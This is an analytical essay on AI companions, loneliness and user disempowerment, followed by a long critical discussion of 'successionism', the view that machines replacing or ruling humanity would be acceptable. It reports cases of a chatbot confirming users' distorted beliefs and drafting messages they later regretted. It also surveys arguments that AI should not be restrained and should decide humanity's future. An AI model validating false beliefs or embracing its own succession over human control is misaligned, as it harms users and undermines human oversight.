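### Heavy users and lonely users

Studies of heavier use have to rely on people who chose to use chatbots more. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants who talked for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. The analysis controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened in their lives during the trial. Someone whose partner left in the second week might feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more because of the breakup.

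In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when about a quarter of that smaller group had stopped using it. People who used chatbots more intensively, or confided in them more, spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lack of human contact mainly explains the lower well-being.

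Their own figures give this explanation only weak support. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive had 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, which accounted for a drop in well-being of only about 0.02 standard deviations. A further drop of 0.06 remained unexplained, although it could be due to chance. The survey also measured chatbot use, human contact and well-being at the same time, so it can't rule out that some people turned to a chatbot because their friends had moved away.

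Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year to find out whether loneliness precedes social use of chatbots or follows it. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, they report that increased social use of chatbots predicted greater loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure, feeling disconnected from others predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonely.

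### Replacing people or filling a gap

Whether an AI companion replaces a person depends on what its user would have done otherwise. Someone who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning, when everyone she knows is asleep, loses no human company, but someone who cancels dinner with a friend to talk to one loses an evening with that friend. The case of a man who starts using a companion after a divorce is harder to judge. At first it gives him company he lacks, but if it makes him less inclined to meet anyone new, he also goes longer without a human partner.

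Many users do seem to lack some human support when they turn to an AI companion. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the 18 users interviewed had often turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. Some practised difficult conversations with it before having them with a person, such as a supervisor. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that roughly a quarter of the users who relied on it heavily appeared to have no working human support, and most of the others had some support that fell short of what they needed.

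A companion may fill such a gap badly. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes Stanford research in which people with few social ties who made virtual friends had poor well-being, though they might have been just as unhappy without the virtual friends. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 39 per cent of Americans said chatbots mostly hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19 per cent said they mostly help. Chatbot users are less worried about their own use. In Pew's February survey, 15 per cent of them said chatbots hurt their relationships with other people, 13 per cent said they helped, and 72 per cent said neither. But most of these users do not use chatbots for company.

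If AI companions replaced partners, fewer people might marry or have children, but these studies provide no evidence on that. The trials lasted only three or four weeks, and the year-long surveys focused mainly on loneliness and well-being. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether people were single, and found that this did not significantly predict how intensively they would use chatbots a year later. Any effect on births would be small for now. If companionship with chatbots halved the birth rate among the 7 per cent of Americans under 30 who report it, births in that age group would fall by about 3.5 per cent.

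### What people approve and what they regret

Besides serving as companions, chatbots take a person's place when people ask them to judge their partners, write their love letters or make their decisions. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied how often such uses could leave people worse off by their own standards. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This kind of disempowerment concerns individuals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control over institutions.

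A chatbot could disempower someone who is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. It might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub, press her into ranking jobs above nature when she doesn't really believe this, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view. Taking advice is not disempowering in itself, and neither is losing a skill such as navigating by the stars.

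The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they looked for conversations in which Claude confirmed a user's belief that the government was watching him, or wrote messages that a user sent word for word. They took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out the irrelevant ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The frequencies are rough, because this is a loose test that counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

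The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Signs of actual harm were rarer. About one conversation in 2,100 showed a user adopting a distorted belief, and about one in 5,600 showed a user acting against their own values. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

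The researchers examined more than half a million conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average when users had adopted distorted beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were distorted.

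Sharma and colleagues did not follow the same people over time, so they cannot show that users who approved later felt regret, though the results look that way. They also identified actions against a user's values partly by expressions of regret, which almost guarantees low ratings for those conversations. They could not tell how users would have rated a more cautious answer. The high ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to have someone else decide, which the researchers accept as a possibility.

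Companies train chatbots partly on people's immediate reactions, so a gap between approval and later judgment matters. A company that tested Kirk and colleagues' chatbots for one session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. But training doesn't have to copy users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

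The gap also weakens the argument that people lose nothing when they freely choose a machine, because that argument treats their choice as evidence of what is good for them. Suppose that on Monday a woman gives a thumbs up to a break-up message Claude wrote for her, and on Tuesday she wishes she had written it herself. Her later judgment draws on more experience, but it isn't always better. She may regret the message only because it ended the relationship, even though it said exactly what she meant. A lack of regret can also mislead, since most of the users who adopted conspiracy theories kept believing them.

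In a better test, researchers would ask regular users to go without their AI companion for a few months, long enough to rebuild some human company, and then ask whether they wanted the companion back. If they did, that would be much stronger evidence that the companion was good for them than a high rating at the end of a chat.

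## Larry Page against Elon Musk: whether a machine successor would be a loss

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk quarrelled over whether it would matter if machines replaced humanity and carried on civilisation without it. Writers on AI call this succession, and they call people who find it acceptable or good successionists. Succession goes further than a man preferring an AI companion to his friends, because he still lives in a world run by people.

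### What Page and Musk said

The best-known account of the quarrel comes from Business Insider, which Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). At Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Page accused him of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life. Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human, I fucking like humanity, dude." Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk gives the same reply but dates the party to 2013.

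The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue, described Page's position more fully in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking how Page could be so sure they wouldn't destroy everything people care about.

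Musk told the story again in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he said that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page answered that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived. This is a much harsher view than the one Tegmark reported in *Life 3.0*, where Page is an optimist who doesn't expect machines to do anything terrible.

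The testimony also served Musk's case, which was that he had founded OpenAI as a charity to counter Google. A jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026) asked Google for comment but printed no reply in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*. Business Insider attributes the end of the friendship to the disagreement about AI, but Musk testified that Page stopped speaking to him after he recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google.

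The charge of speciesism comes from the debate about animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he compared bias towards one's own species with racism and argued that equal pain matters equally, whoever feels it. Page applied the same reasoning to beings made of silicon. But the charge only holds if the machines have interests that somebody is ignoring. Someone who mistakenly thinks a machine feels nothing is not necessarily prejudiced against it.

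### Better lives on the same planet

The philosopher Derek Shiller argued for succession in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He reasons that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so with a fairly small sacrifice. People may soon be able to build artificial creatures with any physical and psychological traits they choose, he argues, and such creatures could have much better lives than humans. He concludes that people should engineer their own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to these creatures.

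Nobody would have to die early, since one generation could have no children. Suppose Earth can support ten billion lives at a time, and that on some scale of well-being an average human life scores 6 and a designed one 9. Total well-being is then 30 billion points lower for every human generation that lives here instead of the designed creatures, while the people who make the change give up parenthood and a human future. That may be a lot to give up, since many people care more about their children than about anything else. Much of their work would also lose its point. A mathematician might still have readers after the change, but somebody looking for a cancer drug would be working for patients who will never exist.

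Bostrom complains that fitness-maximising agents use up matter that could have supported better lives. Shiller's argument has the same form, but with humans using up the matter. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's complaint therefore has to explain why it doesn't also count against humanity. Someone who thinks an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody can reject both arguments.

A reader can accept all of Shiller's premises and still reject the conclusion that humans should go extinct. A successor civilisation that had spread through the solar system would have little need of Earth, so its members could live their better lives without humans dying out. Shiller's conclusion follows only if there is no room beyond Earth, or if humans and their successors cannot live side by side.

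### Children and heirs

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, for helping develop reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and reward. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that the "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why he thinks it is inevitable. No government or other body can speak for all of humanity and decide how the world should be run. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

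The first reason overlooks agreements such as the one on CFCs, which states reached without a world government. The last is true of humans and chimpanzees but much less true among humans, as Bernal's mistaken forecast of rule by scientists shows. The argument is still respectable as a prediction, but it doesn't show that anyone should welcome the result, since people reasonably put off death even though it is inevitable.

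Sutton reaches the stronger conclusion by comparing AI systems with children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which quotes a Wall Street Journal essay, reports that he asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the essayist asked if he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". He told Jacobin, for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), that biological extinction was "not the point", because human understanding and consciousness could "go on without meat humans".

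Most people who want humanity to survive, though, are attached to their families, and to music, jokes and cities with people in them, rather than to human DNA. The comparison with children also doesn't fully support Sutton's argument, since parents who would never want an off-button may still stop a grown son from killing his sister. Musk used the same comparison in court for the opposite purpose. Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reports him as saying that parents can't control a very smart child once it grows up, but can try to teach it honesty and care for humanity. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Jacobin that what Page and Sutton wanted was "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he thought it should be a crime.

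Robin Hanson takes the family comparison literally. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals that exist alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He defines a descendant as any later thing that an earlier thing caused to resemble it, and that tends to produce more of the same. DNA and culture are two ways this happens. A novel that leads other writers to produce similar novels has descendants, and technically so does a pebble that knocks other pebbles in the same direction, although that chain soon ends.

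Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from their makers, most need their makers' support, do the least harm to other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AI systems to qualify because they are already absorbing nearly all the human culture they can, and he writes that DNA was always a temporary way of storing inherited information.

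One of his readers replied that he had not explained why anybody should care about descendants in this sense. Instinct and tradition have led people to love their children but not software, and calling software a descendant doesn't transfer that love to it. An evolved habit of indulgence can also misfire, as when a reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest.

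Hanson could answer that AI systems inherit a great deal from people, whereas the cuckoo inherits nothing from the warbler. But the matter would then depend on his own list, and a line of machines that left no room for human children would do badly on it, because it would harm the other descendants and a superintelligent machine would hardly need its parents' support. He also says that future AI systems are descendants and not rivals, but they would be both if they competed with living people for land and energy.

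### What a successor would need

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research company and organised a symposium on succession at the New York Academy of Sciences, wants a machine successor to have much more than intelligence. He uses "worthy successor" to mean an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide the future of life. He thinks the human species matters because it has some consciousness and some power to keep developing new abilities. A machine might have vastly more of both, and humanity will not stay as it is forever anyway, so he thinks people should aim to build a successor that has both. By the same reasoning, a takeover by an unconscious machine would be a catastrophe.

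Alexander reaches a similar position from the other side. He writes that he first saw an unbridgeable gap between Page's values and Musk's, but then realized he could imagine stories that would put him on either side. In the happy story, AI systems and cyborgs settle the galaxy. They remember humanity fondly, quarrel about politics, and make art as incomprehensible to people as *Ulysses* would be to a caveman. In the unhappy story, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, with no consciousness, art or curiosity anywhere. He expects something in between, and names three features that would decide how he felt about it.

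The most important is consciousness, whose disappearance from the universe Alexander thinks might be a total loss. With luck, any sufficiently clever information processing produces consciousness, so whatever outcompeted humans would have at least as much of it. But perhaps only a few kinds of processing do. He points out that human consciousness seems closely connected with brain waves and that existing AI systems have nothing like them. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows whether brain waves produce consciousness or just accompany it.

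He would also prefer a successor made up of distinct individuals. Companies already run millions of copies of the same AI system, but he is unsure whether many copies working together would resemble a nation or a hive mind. He says little about why this matters, but one reason might be that friendship, love and argument all need at least two parties, so a single enormous mind could compose symphonies and still lack much of what people value.

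The third feature is an interest in art, science and philosophy for their own sake. Some science will survive under any goal, since even the paperclip machine has to study physics to build better factories. But Alexander thinks art may come mostly from a wish to impress others, which a machine with a different sense of self might not have. He suspects that music is a by-product of how human brains developed. If so, a machine designed for one purpose would have no reason to have music, and designers or competitors who cared only about that purpose would remove it. The same could happen to consciousness if a mind could do its work without being conscious.

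Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. People could observe whether machines composed music nobody had asked for, although a system trained on human writing might do so without caring about music. There is no accepted test for consciousness, and what a machine says about itself is of little use when it has learned from its training how people describe their feelings.

This uncertainty is a reason to wait, even for someone who cares only about the successors. If their civilisation might last a billion years, a century's delay loses one ten-millionth of that time. The delay is worth it if a century of research would reduce the risk of an unconscious successor by more than about one in ten million. This calculation leaves out other risks during the delay, such as war. It also assumes that everybody would wait, which Sutton denies in his first reason.

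### Joining the machines

People who dislike the choice between humans and machines sometimes hope to combine the two. In a 2017 blog post quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Sam Altman guessed that humanity would either create digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or find a way to merge with it. He thought merging could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot.

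Alexander doesn't expect humans to merge with machines by default, and he is more confident about this than about anything else in his essay. Surgeons could have implanted swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wanted them to. A calculator in the head is hardly better than one in the hand. A real merger would mean rewiring every part of the brain until it was no longer clear whose brain it was. He also thinks the mixture would soon be worse than the machine alone. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess engine could beat an engine playing by itself, but now the human adds nothing.

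The chess example shows that merging with machines wouldn't keep people competitive, but they might want to merge for other reasons. A woman might join herself to a machine so that its abilities served her own purposes, as Carlsmith's guard serves the parents who hire him. She would still be slower than a machine with no human part. That might not matter to her if she owned property and the law protected it, but merging wouldn't be enough if she had to compete for a living.

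Altman's idea of a merger also included copying brains into computers. Alexander's objections to wiring brains to machines hardly apply to copying, because a copied person has no link between brain and machine to slow her down. But she would face the competitive pressure that Moravec and Bostrom described.

### The alien fleet

Alexander finds that he would still object to a machine successor that met all his conditions, and he uses an example to explain why. Scientists detect a huge alien fleet on its way to Earth and learn from its messages that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. The aliens are far more advanced than humans, and presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own. Alexander asks whether people should use a computer virus or a microbe that might defeat them.

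Alexander bets that even Page would say yes. He doesn't think this makes anyone a speciesist, just as it wouldn't have been racist for a Native American to want his people to survive the English colonists. The aliens would be violating people's rights to life, liberty and property, and a being doesn't lose these rights because a more intelligent one arrives. He adds that aliens who would do this are less superior than they think.

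This is a good answer to the view that Musk attributed to Page, but it is weaker against peaceful succession. The fleet might land, obey every law and outbid people for farmland, as Moravec's robot industries would, until the population dwindled. Or it might arrive after people had stopped having children. Either way, the aliens would have killed and robbed nobody, yet many people would still think that something terrible had happened. Alexander accepts that his objection depends on force, and says he would be most willing to let AI replace humans if it didn't want to do so violently. That leaves open whether agreement would be enough to make replacement acceptable.

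If a machine is a conscious individual that can be harmed, it presumably has some claim to life and liberty too. People may destroy the alien fleet in self-defence, but this wouldn't entitle them to raid a peaceful planet for slaves. So the alien example doesn't answer Page's worry, in Tegmark's account, that people would enslave digital minds.

### Is preferring humans like racism?

Musk replied to Page that he liked humanity. *It’s OK to be biased towards humans*, an essay on an online forum, defends that preference. It starts from the dispute over AI art, in which companies claim that their systems learn as human artists do and so deserve the same freedom to borrow, while artists answer that the systems don't really learn. Both sides assume that anything sufficiently like a human deserves to be treated as one. The essay rejects that assumption, arguing that an AI system might share many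 human abilities and still not be human, and that the purpose of society is to make human lives go well. On this view, it is a mistake to ask for a deeper reason, because every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere.

The obvious objection is that a racist could also say that his reasons stop with his own race. The writer replies that racism is wrong because it diminishes the dignity of other humans. That reply assumes what it needs to prove, because it defines the wrong as something only humans can suffer. A racist could likewise define it as something only members of his own race can suffer.

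The philosopher Bernard Williams had a better reply in his essay "The Human Prejudice". Racists seldom offer a person's race as a complete reason for treating him badly. They add false claims, such as that members of his race are stupid or dishonest. But people offer "she's a human being" as a sufficient reason for helping someone, and they needn't believe anything false about other species to do so. Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who concluded that humanity should be removed. He thought the only question left for a human would be "Which side are you on?"

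Williams shows that the two attitudes differ, but not that preferring humans is always right. Slaveholders often did treat race as a sufficient reason, and they would have been wrong to own people even if they had held no false beliefs. A bias towards humans might mean being attached to them, or it might mean discounting the interests of others and harming them. A couple offered a cleverer, kinder and happier child in exchange for their own would refuse, and nobody would call them prejudiced. They would be prejudiced if they thought that another family's child felt less pain than theirs, or if they took that child's dinner. Similarly, a Welsh speaker can want Welsh to be spoken in a thousand years without believing that English is inferior or trying to stop anyone from speaking it.

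Partiality of this kind is enough to make the end of humanity a loss, however good its successors are. The comparison with racism doesn't undermine this partiality, though it does count against someone who would torture a conscious machine for fun because it isn't human. A harder case is one where humans and conscious machines need the same resources and only one group can have them. Most people would choose humans, but that choice might be difficult to defend if there were a very large number of machines that could suffer.

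One reader of the forum essay described how someone could exploit that last point. If only the capacity to suffer counts, a person who wants a law passed could create a trillion minds designed to suffer terribly unless it passes. They would outnumber living humans by about 120 to one. Another reader asked about a machine that suffers whenever people stop it from taking Earth apart. These examples are good reasons not to base moral weight on a trait that a company can manufacture in any quantity, but weaker reasons to ignore the suffering of minds that already exist. One reader sensibly concluded that people shouldn't create such machines.

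The essay doesn't place much value on species either. It values certain "people-y qualities", which some animals have and which friendly, artistic aliens might have too. On this view, a book of wonderful theorems floating in an empty universe would be worthless because nobody could read it. The essay says that it takes a human to read the book, but by its own account any creature with the right qualities would do. This position is close to Alexander's, with an added attachment to actual people.

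### Bootloaders and resignation in 2026

In 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped people were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and hands control to it. On 5 October 2026, about five months after the trial, he posted that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

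*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects reactions to Musk's post. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying and took it to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that Musk had claimed humanity was building a successor species, and asked another user whether Musk was right. The post is less clear than these reactions suggest, because Musk calls one outcome a success without saying what should happen to people afterwards, and a real bootloader usually stays on the machine. But it is hard to read the post as a complaint, which the 2014 remark clearly was.

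Journalists and academics were already writing about successionists when the post appeared. Sigal Samuel had described them in Vox as people who see AI as humanity's "rightful heir". She explained that they think AI systems could become morally better than humans, so they consider it wrong to restrain these systems or even to give them human values. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström had written an essay about people who welcome the prospect of AI succeeding humanity.

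Émile Torres, a philosopher who belonged to the movement for about ten years before becoming one of its fiercest critics, objects to the term itself. Torres (2026), *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the word covers only people who want newly built machines to displace humanity. Many others in Silicon Valley reject that idea but hope to become digital beings themselves, by merging with machines or copying their minds. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist, arguing that ordinary humans would die out under either plan because they would be useless to their successors and would use up resources the successors wanted.

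The distinction is useful, since a person who becomes digital might keep her memories and friendships, while a new machine would have none. The label is less fair. Torres admits that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would probably never say in public that the human species should die out. Someone who wants digital minds and expects ordinary people to live alongside them isn't wishing for extinction, though they may be badly wrong about what would happen. Whether they are wrong is uncertain, since keeping humans might take very few resources.

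Other people expect humanity to survive but lose control. Teslo (2026) calls this view "handoverism" in *Handing over humanity* and quotes a recent essay in which Alexander says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. This fits Alexander's 2024 argument that the work needed to make a successor people could be proud of was the same work needed to trust it with decisions about humanity's fate. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that such a machine was benevolent.

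Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, reports a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He expected a superintelligent AI to rule over humanity permanently. This was "not my preferred outcome", he said, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence and he saw no other option. He considered it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Teslo says this way of thinking is not unusual there, but that successionism doesn't seem common. Her evidence is a few weeks of conversations, so it can't show how many people in the laboratories hold either view.

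The man shares Sutton's belief that people will lose control, but not his approval. Resignation and approval are easy to confuse from outside, since neither leads anyone to stop building AI. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that resignation may turn into approval. He argues that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and that ideas presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable will spread because they relieve the pain. This is a plausible account of how such ideas could become popular, but it doesn't show why any particular person holds them or whether they are true.

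Belief in inevitability has practical effects, whatever its cause. The writer Jasmine Sun, whose interview Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises, points out that very few people have the skill to build the most advanced systems, so their private opinions carry unusual weight. If most of them conclude that nobody can stop, none of them will try, and the prediction will come true partly because they believed it.

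## A humanity that chooses its own replacement

Alexander's objection to replacement depended on force, so replacement without force is the hardest case for anyone who thinks replacement would be a loss. Suppose people keep their property and their votes, and nobody deceives them about what the machines are. They like machine songs better than human ones, find machine friends kinder and machine partners more attentive, and have fewer children than their parents did. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander included something like this in his happy story about the future, in which humans might die out because sexbots were more fun than real relationships.

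### Half as many each time

If women have one child each on average, every generation is half the size of the last. The table assumes that a generation lasts thirty years.

| Generation | Years from now | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 billion |
| 5 | 150 | 250 million |
| 10 | 300 | 8 million |
| 20 | 600 | 7,600 |
| 25 | 750 | 240 |
| 30 | 900 | 7 |
| 33 | 990 | Fewer than 1 |

This birth rate is low but not fanciful. South Korean women averaged 0.72 children in 2023, according to the country's statistics office.

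The choices behind these figures don't show whether people want humanity to continue. Someone who plays a machine's songs prefers them to the other songs on offer, and someone who has one child instead of two prefers a smaller family. A woman can consistently want a machine partner, one child and a human race that never ends. But humanity's survival is a public good like the ones Bostrom worried about, and her having a second child would make no noticeable difference to it. A thousand years of free choices could therefore end the human race even if everyone who made them would have voted against that.

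The arithmetic also assumes that everyone behaves alike. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a community whose women average four children, and that all the children stay. The community starts with eight million people and doubles each generation while everyone else halves. After five generations the two groups are about equal, at 250 million each, and after ten the community numbers eight billion. If half of its children leave, it holds steady at eight million, and it shrinks only if more than half leave. Humanity therefore dies out by choice only if nearly everyone comes to prefer machines, including most children of parents who reject them. That is unlikely, but it could happen if the machines were appealing enough.

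A vote could show what people wanted for humanity as a whole. If they voted to pay for larger families, the decline might stop. The case is harder to judge if they understood the figures and voted to accept the decline.

### Three accounts of a good life

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. A woman in the tenth generation might have a machine partner and machine friends, listen only to machine music and have no children.

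On a preference-satisfaction theory, her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. She wanted good company and good music, and she has both. If she also wants humanity to continue, that want will go unmet, but only long after she dies. Whether this makes her life worse depends on which wants count. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger and hoping for a cure. If the stranger later recovers and Parfit never hears of it, Parfit's life hardly seems to have gone better. One response is to count only wants about a person's own life. The end of humanity then doesn't make the woman's life worse unless she has made its survival part of her life, for instance by campaigning for larger families for thirty years.

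Hedonists think only pleasure and pain matter. If a machine partner makes the woman happier than a husband would have, she is better off with the machine, whether or not it feels anything for her. A hedonist who adds up everyone's happiness may still regret the people who never live. The next thirty-three generations would have contained 264 billion people if the population had stayed at eight billion, but in the falling population they contain only about eight billion. Machines that felt pleasure could make up the difference many times over, so this hedonist has reason to mind only if the machines feel too little pleasure to do so.

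According to objective-list theories, some things make a person's life better even if the person neither wants nor enjoys them. Most lists include friendship, knowledge and achievement. If the woman's machine friends are conscious and care about her for her own sake, she probably has real friendship. If they only act as if they care, she lacks something important however contented she is, and so does everyone else who lives as she does. It would be hard to believe a list on which a good life required parenthood, since many childless people live excellent lives.

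The best-known argument against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neuropsychologists offer to float a person in a tank and use electrodes in his brain to give him any experiences he likes, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While he is in the tank, he will believe the experiences are real. Nozick thought people would have good reason to refuse, because they want to actually do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that humans haven't made up.

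Much of life with machines is unlike the tank. Someone who plays chess against a computer is really playing chess, and someone moved by a machine's symphony is really hearing it. Love is different because it requires somebody to do the loving. If there is nobody there, a woman who feels loved by her machine partner isn't loved. She may never find out whether somebody is there, even if nobody lies to her.

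People may also refuse the tank partly out of habit. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could return to a real life, about which he told them nothing. Nearly half chose to stay. People evidently care about more than contact with reality, and many are reluctant to leave the life they know. People who grew up with machine partners might be just as reluctant to exchange them for human ones.

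### When a preference settles the matter

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that people adjust to fit what they can get, usually without noticing. Satisfying such a want may not show that a person is well off.

Elster distinguished this from learning. Suppose a man moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer the city. He has probably learned something about the two ways of life if he still prefers the city after moving back, but he is just adapting if his taste changes every time he moves. Elster also pointed out that someone free to choose either of two things can't want one merely because it is all he can have.

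By that standard, the first people to choose machine partners do well, because human partners are all around them and many will have tried both. In the twenty-fifth generation, 240 people are left on Earth, and a woman who says she never wanted a human husband is in much the same position as the fox. The problem begins well before that, because each generation's free choices reduce the choices open to the next. Once nine people in ten have machine partners, anyone who wants a human one has to look among the remaining tenth.

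In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had never had much choice. They were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but seemed to feel no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think of their situation as bad. Nussbaum therefore proposed judging people's situation by a list of capabilities, the real opportunities that everyone should have, which include play and affiliation with other people. Because the list concerns opportunities, a person who fasts when there is food in the house isn't deprived. Likewise, a woman who prefers a machine's company isn't deprived if she has plenty of willing human friends, but her descendants may have no opportunity for human friendship at all.

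An anti-paternalist can reply that all preferences are shaped by other people and by culture. A man who wants a human wife learned to want one from his parents, his friends and films. Critics tend to call a preference adaptive when they already dislike it. Anyone who wants to overrule the woman's choice of partner has to know better than she does what is good for her, and people who were confident that they knew this about others have a poor record. For much of the twentieth century, for example, many doctors were sure that gay men would be better off with wives.

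This is a strong argument against interference. Users of today's AI companions sometimes regret what they approved of earlier, which is a good reason to warn people and make it easy for them to stop, but not to forbid the choice. The argument doesn't show that nothing has been lost, though. When a man burns his grandmother's letters, something is lost even if he had every right to burn them and never misses them.

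### Keeping what exists

Valuable things already disappear through free choices. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman describes the dialects of Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps. They have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts, which were once a staple food, and the word for chestnut porridge differs between neighbouring villages. Every hundred yards of the path from the village of Sellero to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people now drive up too fast to need the names, and they no longer speak the dialect. Nobody forced them to give it up, and even the old don't want to return to the life of fifty years ago, when they couldn't always count on a meal. Lederman thinks life there is better on the whole, but that it is still reasonable to grieve for the dialect.

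The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them, which would explain this grief. He thought an owner who destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one from the same bronze mistreats the first, as if it were only a container for beauty. Nobody minds exchanging one $10 note for another, because a banknote has only instrumental value. A statue has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, so its owner should care about the statue itself as well as the amount of beauty in the world.

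Cohen's bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses the idea as a rule that one thing should replace another only if

y − x > Δ

Here x is the value of the existing thing, y is the value of its replacement, and Δ is the extra weight the existing thing gets because it already exists. Suppose humanity is worth 100 and has an extra weight of 20. A successor worth 115 should not replace it, but one worth 130 should. Shiller could therefore accept Cohen's principle and argue that his designed creatures would be better by a wide enough margin.

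Bader objects that the successor would gain its own extra weight once it existed. If that weight were also 20, the successor worth 115 would now count for 135, against 120 for the humanity it had replaced. People should then dread the change beforehand, while anyone looking back should be glad of it. He concludes that it would be better to treat existing things as having a status that people must respect than to give them extra value. But the change of attitude he describes is ordinary. A couple can reasonably hate leaving their old town and, ten years later, reasonably be glad they left because of the friends they have made since.

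A different objection is that people don't try to keep everything valuable. Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, mentions sandcastles and chalk drawings on pavements, which nobody has reason to preserve for ever, and pleasant sensations, which anyone would exchange for better ones. One could argue that there is no reason to preserve humanity for ever either, since nearly every species that has ever lived is extinct. But children expect the tide to wash their sandcastles away, whereas people have generally tried to keep their families, cities and religions going.

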